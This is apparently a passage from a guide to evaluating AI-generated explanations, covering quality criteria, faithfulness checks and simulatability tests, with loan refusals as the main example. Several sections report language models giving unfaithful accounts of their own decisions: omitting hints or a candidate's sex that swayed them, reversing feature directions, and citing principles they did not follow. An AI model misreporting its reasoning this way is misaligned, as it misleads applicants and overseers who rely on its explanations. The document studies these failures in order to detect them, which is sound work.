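| | Contrastivity | Shows the difference from another outcome | Has it: "Applicants with your income but half your debt were approved" |
| | Comprehensibility | Uses concepts and relations that people understand | Lacks it: "Feature 41 was too high" |
| Presentation | Compactness | Is short and doesn't repeat itself | Lacks it: gives the debt ratio as a reason three times |
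| | Composition | Has a clear structure | Has it: separate headings for the reasons and the next steps |
| | Confidence | Communicates how certain the model is | Has it: "The model put the risk of missed payments at 70%" |
| | Translucence | Admits the explanation's own limits | Has it: "This letter leaves out fourteen smaller factors" |
| User-centred | Actionability | Helps the reader decide what to do next | Has it: "Send us proof that you repaid the 2024 debt" |
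| | Personalization | Fits this reader's needs | Has it: explains "debt ratio" to a first-time borrower |
| | Coherence | Agrees with what the reader knows and expects | Lacks it: "Your high income lowered your score" |
| | Controllability | Lets the reader question or refine it | Has it: a link for asking about any reason |
| | Novelty | Tells the reader something new | Lacks it: "You applied for a loan of €10,000" |

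### Where the list came from

This list is based on twelve properties that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) drew up in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* by merging terms from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation. They call the properties the Co-12 because every name begins with "co".

One review used twelve properties of a good explanation to assess 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. Only 22% included a study with people, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the subject. Papers that did measure quality mostly covered one or two properties. None of the conferences specialised in human-computer interaction, so user studies may be more common in the field as a whole. Still, the twelve properties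 summarise what researchers think a good explanation needs, and few of the papers had checked this with readers.

Nejadgholi and colleagues kept ten of the twelve names. They split *context* (relevance to the user's needs) into personalization and actionability, because language models can adapt a text to its reader more easily than older methods could. They also added translucence and novelty, and renamed *covariate complexity* as comprehensibility. All five new names match criteria that Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, had compiled from the literature.

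Renaming the property "comprehensibility" changes what a designer is likely to test. The old name referred to covariates, which are features such as the debt ratio, and the property concerned whether the features in an explanation, and the relations between them, meant anything to people. Software can sometimes check this, for example by testing whether a group of image patches always shows the same part of an animal. Liao and colleagues define comprehensibility as being easy to understand, which depends on the reader.

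The 2025 list uses the new name but keeps a description close to the old one, and a text can satisfy either without satisfying the other. "Feature 41 was too high" is easy to read but refers to a meaningless concept. A sixty-word sentence about debt may use only familiar concepts and still be too hard for most readers to follow. Designers should check both the wording and the concepts, particularly because language models write so fluently that an unfamiliar concept is easy to miss.

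The 2025 description also drops a condition from continuity. Nauta and colleagues applied continuity to small input changes that leave the model's response nearly the same. Designers should keep that condition, because the explanation should change a lot if one more euro of debt turns an approval into a refusal.

### Measuring the qualities

Liao and colleagues recommend measuring comprehensibility, actionability, personalization, coherence and novelty through people's responses. A score for any of these qualities means little unless the designer specifies whose responses count. The table gives one possible measure for each quality, and several of these measures adapt methods from the review by Nauta and colleagues.

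| Quality | One way to measure it | Must the designer name a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Extract each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and compare them with the evidence | No |
| Completeness | Calculate the share of the total attribution that the named factors cover | No |
| Consistency | Generate the text repeatedly and compare the results | No |
| Continuity | Change the input slightly without changing the output, and compare the texts | No |
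| Contrastivity | Check that explanations of refusals and approvals differ | No |
| Comprehensibility | Ask readers questions about the text and time their answers | Yes |
| Compactness | Count words, factors and repetitions | Only to set the limit |
| Composition | Have readers find a fact in different layouts | Usually |
| Confidence | Compare the stated certainty with how often the model is right | No |
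| Translucence | Check the text against a list of the explanation's known limits | Only to test whether readers notice them |
| Actionability | See whether readers can choose and carry out a useful next step | Yes |
| Personalization | Ask readers whether the detail and style suit them | Yes |
| Coherence | Ask readers whether the reasons fit what they know | Yes |
| Controllability | Measure how much the text improves after feedback | Usually |
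| Novelty | Ask readers which facts they already knew | Yes |

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the check on rank, direction and value, and sends mismatches back to the writer for correction. A text can get a perfect score even when the evidence is wrong, because the check only tests whether the text matches the evidence.

Nauta and colleagues describe an automatic measure of actionability that replaces readers by assigning each suggested change a penalty. Becoming younger has an infinite penalty, and raising income by 50,000 has a larger one than raising it by 5,000. But somebody has to set these penalties, and they differ between a student and a surgeon, so the measure still depends on who the reader is.

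The qualities also overlap. "With €3,000 less debt you would have qualified" is both contrastive and actionable, so a designer who adds up scores for each quality may count the same sentence twice. Short texts are often easier to understand, but Liao and colleagues note that compactness doesn't guarantee comprehensibility.

### Keeping the wording or the substance fixed

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so they rarely satisfy the literal definition of consistency. Two letters about the same refusal may give the same reasons in different words, which most applicants wouldn't mind, or they may give different reasons. A designer has to decide which of these differences to rule out.

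*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change their reasons when someone repeats a request. The models recommended a financial adviser for a client, or rated how risky a prompt was, and listed the three factors that had influenced them most. The table shows how many of the three positions changed when the request was repeated.

| Task | Models used their own words | Models chose from fixed names |
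|---|---|---|
| Recommending an adviser | 93% | 24% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 86% | 24% |

Some of this improvement comes only from eliminating differences in wording, because "savings" and "money available to invest" count as different answers when models use their own words. The remaining 24% are changes in the factors or their order, and designers should worry about these. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) found a similar weakness when models explained why a text was or wasn't toxic. Their reasons were plausible, but only the largest model, Llama-70B, could uphold them when prompted again.

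*NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, had better results. Over 30 runs, its texts mentioned essentially the same clinical factors, though the wording could vary. Working from SHAP values probably helped, since the explainer didn't have to generate its own reasons each time.

For most explanations, the designer should keep the substance the same each time the system generates the text: the factors, their directions and order, any numbers, and any suggested change. The designer can test this by generating the text twenty times for each of a few dozen cases, extracting these items and comparing them across the versions of each case. The exact wording also matters for legal notices, appeal instructions and anything an examiner may later review. Fixed templates work for the notices and instructions. For other text that an examiner may review, the organisation should keep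 a copy of what it originally sent.

A stored text is perfectly consistent, but it also repeats any mistakes each time it is used. Pawar and colleagues point out that, more generally, giving the same three factors every time doesn't show that they are the right ones.

### Conflicts between the qualities

**Correctness and comprehensibility.** Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that a correct explanation may be too complex for a non-expert. Much of that complexity comes from completeness. "Your debt ratio lowered your score" can be correct and easy to understand, even though it is incomplete.

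A harder case is a model that relies on something with no everyday name, such as a combination of twelve spending patterns. Calling it "your spending habits" is clear but vague enough to mislead. Nauta and colleagues pass on a suggestion from the researcher Herman to get the content right first, without simplifying it, and then adapt it to the reader. The designer then has an accurate version to compare with the simple one.

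**Completeness and compactness.** In the NEURON experiment, the raw SHAP values were complete but scored 0.558 out of 1 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement. The written explanations scored 0.807, and the factors they mentioned still covered 94% of the SHAP total. A short text therefore leaves out little when a few factors dominate, but it would leave out much more if seventeen factors mattered equally.

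A designer can set a minimum coverage, such as 80% of the total attribution. The explanation should then include the number of factors it leaves out.

An explanation can be correct without being coherent, which means fitting what people already know. Nauta and colleagues use the example of an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow conflicts with what people know about dogs, but it is correct and exposes a bad classifier. One that highlighted the animal's ears would seem more sensible but hide the problem.

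Language models can produce this kind of sensible but false explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models use SHAP values to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Particular values in a person's file triggered plausible but false statements in some explanations. Because those values were more common in some social groups than others, some groups received less accurate explanations.

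Common automatic scores can miss this problem. Researchers often measure how closely a generated explanation matches one written by a person, which Nauta and colleagues classify as a test of coherence. Such a test could give a high score to the explanation about the husky's ears. Designers should score coherence separately from correctness and set no minimum for it, since a surprising explanation may be the first sign of a faulty model.

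**Novelty and faithfulness.** General knowledge that the explainer adds may be new to the reader but unrelated to the decision, so it belongs in a separate paragraph that says so. New information can also come from the evidence. A sample letter from Van den Bulck and colleagues tells a refused applicant that the requested 48-month repayment period is much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The applicant probably didn't know this average, which the researchers had put in the prompt.

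**Personalization and equal treatment.** Van den Bulck and colleagues also varied whether the explainer was given a person's protected characteristics, such as sex, age or race. When models had this information, they gave less explanation to some groups or described their cases more negatively. These groups have historically faced discrimination or are stereotypically associated with worse outcomes. Withholding the characteristics removed most of these differences, but removing the differences in accuracy required a more faithful model.

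None of the fifteen qualities compares groups of readers. A bank could therefore have good average scores for all of them and still give women worse explanations than men. It should calculate the scores for each group separately.

### How priorities change with the use

Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate twelve qualities for several uses of an AI system. The workers considered a personal investment tool, and each expert considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The experts' priorities varied significantly with the use, but not with the application. The table gives selected average ratings out of 5 from both groups, using the 2025 list's names for the qualities.

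| Quality | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Confidence | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Translucence | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Actionability | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Personalization | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Compactness | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Correctness had the highest average rating across all uses, and novelty the lowest. Completeness varied most between the two uses in the table. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone making a decision needs to know how certain the prediction is. Workers rated personalization 4.09 for adjusting how a system behaves, while experts rated it 2.94, so designers shouldn't rely on experts to guess what readers want.

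The survey collected experts' opinions about imagined tasks, and people who say they want a complete explanation might not read one. The experts were 32 researchers and 3 data scientists. The survey also left out consistency, contrastivity and composition. It is good evidence that one ranking won't suit every use, but the exact ratings are too uncertain to settle close choices.

### Additions for legal purposes

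In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), a study of European law, Fresz and colleagues extended the original twelve properties to seventeen. The five additions are:

- *Consilience*: whether to use more than one explanation method.
- *Computations*: whether the system can produce the explanation in a practical amount of time.
- *Coverage*: whether the explanation concerns one decision or the whole model.
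- *Counterability*: whether people have a way to object.
- *Constancy*: whether the organisation can store the explanation.

Most of these are requirements for the organisation, and better wording wouldn't meet them. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 workshop paper on the EU's AI Act by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, drops all of them except computations and reduces the seventeen properties to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. In their view, faithfulness matters to everyone, while people affected by a decision also need intuitiveness and actionability, and auditors need verifiability.

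A list of six qualities is easier to manage, but it loses some useful distinctions. It combines correctness and completeness under faithfulness, although the survey suggests that an auditor needs far more completeness than a decision-maker does. Krutský and colleagues drop constancy because computers can save any explanation, but an auditor needs to know that the bank did save it. Designers should keep counterability and constancy on a separate list of the organisation's duties.

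Verifiability is a better requirement than coherence. An explanation is verifiable if an expert can use it to check the model against expert knowledge, whether or not the two agree. The explanation that highlights the snow is verifiable because anyone who knows about dogs can see from it what is wrong with the classifier.

### A method for choosing

Liao and colleagues suggest combining the scores for all the qualities into a weighted sum, with the survey ratings as weights. If *qᵢ* is the score for quality *i*, between 0 and 1, and *wᵢ* is its importance, the total as a share of the maximum is

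*Q* = Σ *wᵢqᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

This weighted score could be useful for comparing texts that are already acceptable, but it is dangerous as the only test. With the decision-support ratings for all twelve qualities, correctness has only about 9% of the total weight, so a completely false explanation that was perfect in every other way would score about 91%.

Nauta and colleagues argue that explanation methods should meet minimum standards, which suggests a safer procedure:

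1. Choose three or four required qualities, always including correctness. Give each a measure and a minimum level.
2. Reject any version that misses a minimum, however well it does elsewhere.
3. Rank the other qualities by how much their absence would hinder this reader's objective, and use the ranking to choose among the remaining versions.
4. Write down which qualities the explanation will sacrifice, so that nobody later mistakes the choice for an oversight.

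The table applies this to the drone system, for an operator who has twenty seconds to respond and an auditor who reviews the case months later. The minimum levels are illustrative.

| | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Notice when an alert is wrong | Decide whether the response followed policy |
| Correctness | No false statements in 200 test texts | The same, with a log entry to support every claim |
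| Other required qualities | Confidence: at least 95% of "High" alerts are right. Compactness: at most 40 words | Completeness: every recorded input and rule that affected the decision. Consistency: the original text, word for word. Translucence: a list of anything missing from the record |
| Ranked next | Contrastivity, comprehensibility, composition | Composition, confidence, contrastivity |
| Sacrificed | Completeness, novelty | Compactness, personalization, novelty |

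The operator has a twenty-second deadline, so the explanation must be compact. Compactness came last for decision support in the survey, but the survey's tasks had no such deadline. Because short explanations can encourage people to follow wrong advice, the operator also needs a reliable confidence level.

The size of the test also matters. Even if a test of 200 texts finds no false statements, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, which may be too high for a system that sends thousands of alerts. If no version meets all the minimums, the designer should improve the evidence, change the format or use a fixed template rather than lower the standard for correctness.

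## Checking that the explanation is true to the system

A fluent explanation can be wrong about the system because a language model produces text that is likely given its prompt. Its training data includes many refusal letters, so it can write a convincing reason for refusing a loan regardless of what the bank's model relied on.

If a separate explainer wrote the text, software can compare it with the evidence in the prompt, and the bank can test that evidence against its model. To check a self-explanation, testers usually have to change the model's input and see whether its behaviour fits the stated reasons.

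### Comparing the text with the evidence

Suppose the evidence for one refusal lists three features:

| Feature | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 48% | Towards refusal | 1 |
| Years in current job | 6 | Towards approval | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | Towards refusal | 3 |

The explainer writes: "We refused your application mainly because you missed one payment. Your debts come to 48% of your income, and you have spent only six years in your current job." The numbers are all correct, but the order of importance is wrong, because the debt ratio mattered most. The explanation also gets the direction of one factor wrong, because the six years counted in the applicant's favour.

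*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a check on rank, direction and value that would find both mistakes. A language model, the extractor, records these items from the letter and leaves a blank for any that are missing. Ordinary software then compares the record with the evidence. The extractor shouldn't see the evidence, since it might copy the right answers from there.

Extractors are fairly reliable. In *How good is my story?* (2024), an early test of the method, the extractor caught every deliberately corrupted text and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely right.

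This method scores values, directions and order separately. Each score is the number of correct statements divided by the number the extractor found. Blanks, where the letter leaves out one of these details, don't count, so a vague letter can score 100%. For example, "Your job history also played a part" gives no direction, so it can't be marked wrong on direction. A designer should therefore report the number of blanks along with the scores.

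The table shows how often five models described the evidence correctly in explanations of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education.

| Explainer | Values | Directions | Order | Directions, credit decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
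| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

A check of numbers alone, like PONTE's, would miss most of these mistakes. The smaller models copied values well but often reversed the direction of a feature's effect, and XstrAI's patient texts also fell short on direction. In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, presumably because it sounds like a disadvantage.

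Sometimes the evidence contained no reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three features in the evidence pointed towards passing, but the system had still assigned the student to remedial classes. It did so whenever the predicted risk of failing reached 10%. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral described strengths as weaknesses. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had faced challenges in the past. A designer can prevent this by having software check that at least one listed feature supports the decision before requesting an explanation. If none does, the text should explain the threshold.

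### Testing the evidence itself

Attribution methods are approximations, so the evidence they produce needs its own test. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined whether the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest are the ones the model is most sensitive to. (LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case.) Both methods failed 6% of the time on California house prices, but on wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. The wine data has eleven correlated chemical measurements, which make it harder to tell which one the model is responding to. Loan data has the same problem, since income, savings and loan size tend to rise together.

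The bank can test an attribution directly by rerunning its own model. If SHAP ranks the debt ratio first, replacing the applicant's ratio with a typical one should usually move the score more than doing the same to job tenure. The bank can check a counterfactual even more easily by entering the changed application. Most scoring models return the same score for the same input, so one run is enough.

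Attributions can also show when a language model misreports its own decisions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial records and report whether each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, then compared the reports with SHAP values for the same models. For Gemma-2-9B, asking for a rationale raised agreement only from 50.0% to 57.2%, and guessing would give about 50%. The reports seemed to follow what the features' names suggested (for example, that "debt" is bad) more than how the features had affected the predictions.

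### Testing a model that explains itself

Suppose a language model decides loan applications itself, and explains one refusal by citing high debts and a missed payment. A tester can check this in five steps:

1. *Repeat the original case.* Run the unchanged application 20 or 30 times and record each decision and its reasons. This shows how often the model refuses the application, and how much its reasons vary by chance.
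2. *Change something the explanation cites.* Replace the high debts with ordinary ones, leave everything else alone, and run the application the same number of times. If the debts mattered, the model should refuse less often.
3. *Change something the explanation omits.* Try the postcode, the applicant's sex, or a note giving a colleague's opinion. If the refusal rate moves, the explanation left out an influence.
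4. *Change something that shouldn't matter.* Reword a sentence or remove a comma. If this moves the refusal rate as much as the change to the debts did, the result for the debts means little.
5. *See whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions* on similar applications. This measures simulatability.

Every run needs a new session. Otherwise, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, a model may give the expected answer only because the earlier conversation included a request for it.

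*Would this change your answer?* gives a clear example of changing a possible cause of a model's answer to test its effect. The model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function, randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, compared with only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the names were the likely cause. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1–2.

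In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show why the omitted inputs matter. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with different skills. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. If sex had been irrelevant, the model would still have chosen the 26-year-old about 74% of the time. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. The explanations cited age and skills, but never sex, so changing only the cited inputs would not have revealed its influence.

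For each item of information in a question, Matton and colleagues estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations present it as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two estimates, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the information that affects the answers.

### What behavioural tests have found

Much of this research follows a 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put misleading cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models often gave other reasons in their explanations.

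Madsen and colleagues tested explanations that make a checkable claim. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a software job. When asked for a small edit to the CV that would change its answer, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. It accepted the edited CV in a new session, so the explanation passed the test. The researchers also asked models to list or delete the words that their answer depended on, and checked whether the models could still answer without those words.

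The most faithful type of explanation varied by model, even on a single task. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, edits were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and deletions for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. The models they tested are now old, but designers still need to test the exact combination of model, task and explanation type they plan to use.

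Mayne and colleagues argue that tests with planted cues become less useful as models improve, because newer models increasingly ignore the cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found that whether models ignore a cue depends on its type. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. Putting the correct answer at position B in every example had almost no effect, but a line stating that a wrong option was correct led the models to choose it 74–85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those tests, and the other two models almost never did. An explanation that omits a hint the model followed is unfaithful, even though it is not very surprising that a model follows an explicit hint from a user.

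In 2026, *Would this change your answer?* found similar omissions in cases where a user's opinion or another cue had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed the answer to the cue in 1% of these cases when the cue was an opinion, and in 9% when it was a hint on an exam question. After the model was trained on explanations, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't. A test therefore needs both kinds of case, because otherwise a model that always attributes its answer to the cue would get a perfect score.

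Two medical studies tested explanations by removing the information they cited. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question quoted in each reasoning step, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and removed each medical concept that a model said had mattered. The answer changed 23.3% of the time.

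These figures don't show that 77% or 90% of the reasons were false. If a bank would refuse an applicant for either high debts or missed payments, fixing only one of them won't change the decision, though both reasons are genuine. Medical questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations.

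Some of the 23.3% may also be noise. Bolla and colleagues counted any new answer as proof that the concept had mattered, and their scores were higher on questions where the model's answers already varied from run to run. Random changes would produce that pattern. The paper also presents as a paradox that cited concepts seemed to matter more often when the model's answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Random changes would help explain this too, because a model's answers probably vary more on questions it gets wrong.

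### Measuring simulatability

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the system will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of this. In forward simulation, someone reads a case and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the case, output and explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of the case. The counterfactual test is harder to pass by accident, because in forward simulation the explanation can reveal the output. For example, an explanation of a refusal usually reveals that the model refused.

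Mayne and colleagues used the counterfactual test, with other language models as predictors. Each predictor guesses first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanation reduced the predictor's errors by a third. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor. When accuracy is already high, small changes produce large gains. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives 0.40, so a designer should report both accuracies along with the gain.

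The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most of them, Mayne and colleagues paired real records that differed in at most two features, instead of having a language model invent the changes. They used five predictors to evaluate explanations from models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, and the Gemma models showed a similar trend, but the proprietary models showed no clear pattern. Gains varied more across tasks than across models, from an average of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have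 achieved a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the explanations that misled all five predictors. It considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Self-explanations were only slightly more useful than other models' explanations. They produced normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the model family, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for other models' explanations. Other models' explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge.

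*Would this change your answer?* reached a less favourable result. It collected unexpected behaviour from long, open-ended conversations and asked models to explain it. Before any special training, the explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues used structured records, which resemble the form behind a loan decision, so a modest gain is plausible for loan explanations. A general chatbot's explanation of odd behaviour deserves much less confidence.

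Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models used as predictors often solved the original task themselves and barely used the explanations. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. When the researchers hid those names, the best "explanation" just revealed the name of the predicted class. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid both problems because their baseline predictor is already given the task and the original answer. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors and including many cases in which the system is wrong, since solving the task correctly doesn't predict the system's answer in those cases.

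### Objections to changing the input

In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue on three grounds that existing tests based on changing the input are not suitable for self-explanations.

The first problem is that answers and reasons vary from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Running every version of the case several times largely solves this, although it takes more compute.

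Language models are also sensitive to changes that people would consider trivial, such as spacing or punctuation. Besides removing concepts from questions, Bolla and colleagues reworded each question without changing its medical content. The medical model OpenBioLLM changed its answer after 51% of the rewordings, but after only 28% of the removals. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax also changed their answers slightly more often after a rewording than after the removal of a supposedly important concept. A changed answer from these models is therefore poor evidence that the removed concept mattered. This is why the procedure above includes a change that shouldn't matter.

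Finally, a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or react to the unnatural text that an edit creates. Some models still label a review as positive or negative after testers remove every word that expresses an opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words. Unnatural text is harder to deal with, because a blanked-out sentence could make a model guess or refuse to answer. Replacing one realistic value with another is better than deleting it, and comparing pairs of real cases is better still.

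For these reasons, the tests need controls, but they are still worth running. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends such experiments because nobody can score faithfulness from the output alone, though it warns that a changed answer does not by itself show that an explanation was faithful.

Different tests can also give conflicting results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked self-explanations with two faithfulness measures, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, and found that the rankings could differ substantially. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the designer names the test.

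### What a designer can claim

Each test supports a narrow claim.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with the evidence | The text reports the evidence correctly | Whether the evidence describes the system |
| Rerun the system to test the evidence | The system responds to these changes as the evidence predicts | How it responds to other changes |
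| Repeat the run | The model gives stable reasons | Whether the reasons are true |
| Change a cited input | That input affected this decision | Whether it was the main reason |
| Change an omitted input | The test found no effect from that input | Whether something else influenced the decision |
| Measure simulatability | Explanations of this kind help predict the system on similar cases, on average | Whether any one explanation is true |

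None of the behavioural tests shows how a model computes its answer. Madsen and colleagues mention other researchers' argument that tests like theirs measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. A model could also pass trivially, for example by deleting the whole text when asked to delete the words its answer depended on, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

A bank with a separate scoring model can therefore make stronger claims than one whose language model both decides and explains. It could truthfully report that it compared every letter with the evidence and reran its model to confirm every change it suggested. A bank with a self-explaining model could report only how the model behaved in the cases the bank tested. This is a good reason to use a separate explainer when the decision is important.

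### Why usefulness is not enough

Explanations should be judged on faithfulness as well as on whether they help people act (actionability), even though faithfulness is hard to establish. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to actionability, but call it "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". People cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and a faithful one can still be too technical to use.

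They recommend tightly constrained prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step for systems that turn technical evidence into prose. For self-explanations, they suggest treating the text as an argument for people to assess. A doctor could read a model's case for and against several diagnoses, compare it with the patient's results, and benefit even if the text does not describe how the model works.

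This is reasonable for a doctor, who can check the argument and makes the final decision. A refused loan applicant has asked why the bank said no, and usually can't check the answer. If the letter gives debt as the reason but the model relied on the postcode, the applicant could spend a year paying off the debt, then reapply and be refused again.

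## Testing explanations with people and with automated judges

An explanation can report a system's reasons accurately and still not help its reader. A loan officer may skim it, take its fluency as a sign of quality, and approve the system's mistake. Checking the explanation against the system won't reveal this problem, so evaluators have to study how readers use the explanation.

### Three settings for a test

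The last row of the 2025 classification, "Evaluation setting", has three levels from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). The levels differ in whether people take part and how closely their task resembles the real one.

| Setting | Example for loan explanations | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded: no people | Software counts reversed directions in 2,000 letters | Whether the text meets a defined standard | Whether meeting that standard helps anyone |
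| Human-grounded: people on a simplified task | Online volunteers read an invented application and predict the model's decision | Whether ordinary readers understand the text | Whether people would use it the same way at work |
| Application-grounded: real users on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation | Whether decisions improve | Whether the result holds for another bank or task |

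Costs rise steeply from the first setting to the last. Zytek and colleagues' automatic grading cost less than a cent per explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, paid 320 people $3.75 each, or $1,200 in total, for a 15-minute online experiment. Experts cost more and are harder to find. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students to assess 80 chest X-rays each, after three radiologists had annotated 160 cases. Even that experiment did not reach the third setting, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

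A designer can run automatic checks on every draft of a prompt, use a simplified task to choose between the two or three best versions, and reserve tests with real users for the version the organisation intends to launch. Doshi-Velez and Kim think automatic measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also accept automatic measures when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Without validation, a team can spend months improving a score that makes no difference to readers.

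### Over-reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a system that is right in 80 of them. Rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, so rejecting wrong advice produces a correct decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
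| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |

With the explanations, the officer rejected six fewer pieces of correct advice but followed six more pieces of wrong advice, so overall accuracy stayed the same. A researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanations had no effect.

Whether this trade-off is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every mistake counts as one unit of harm, the total is 18 with or without explanations. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, explanations raise the total from 50 to 74.

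The result also depends on how often the system is right during the test. Suppose the officer keeps following right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Explanations would then lower the officer's accuracy from 74% to 63% if the system were right half the time, but raise it from 86% to 92% if the system were right 95% of the time. A researcher could make the same explanations look harmful or helpful by changing the mix of cases.

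A test should report how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The difference between these rates shows how well people can tell good advice from bad. In the example, this difference falls from 47.5 percentage points to 25. With both rates, the designer can estimate what would happen at the real system's error rate, provided people don't change their habits as the system improves.

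### Experiments with wrong answers

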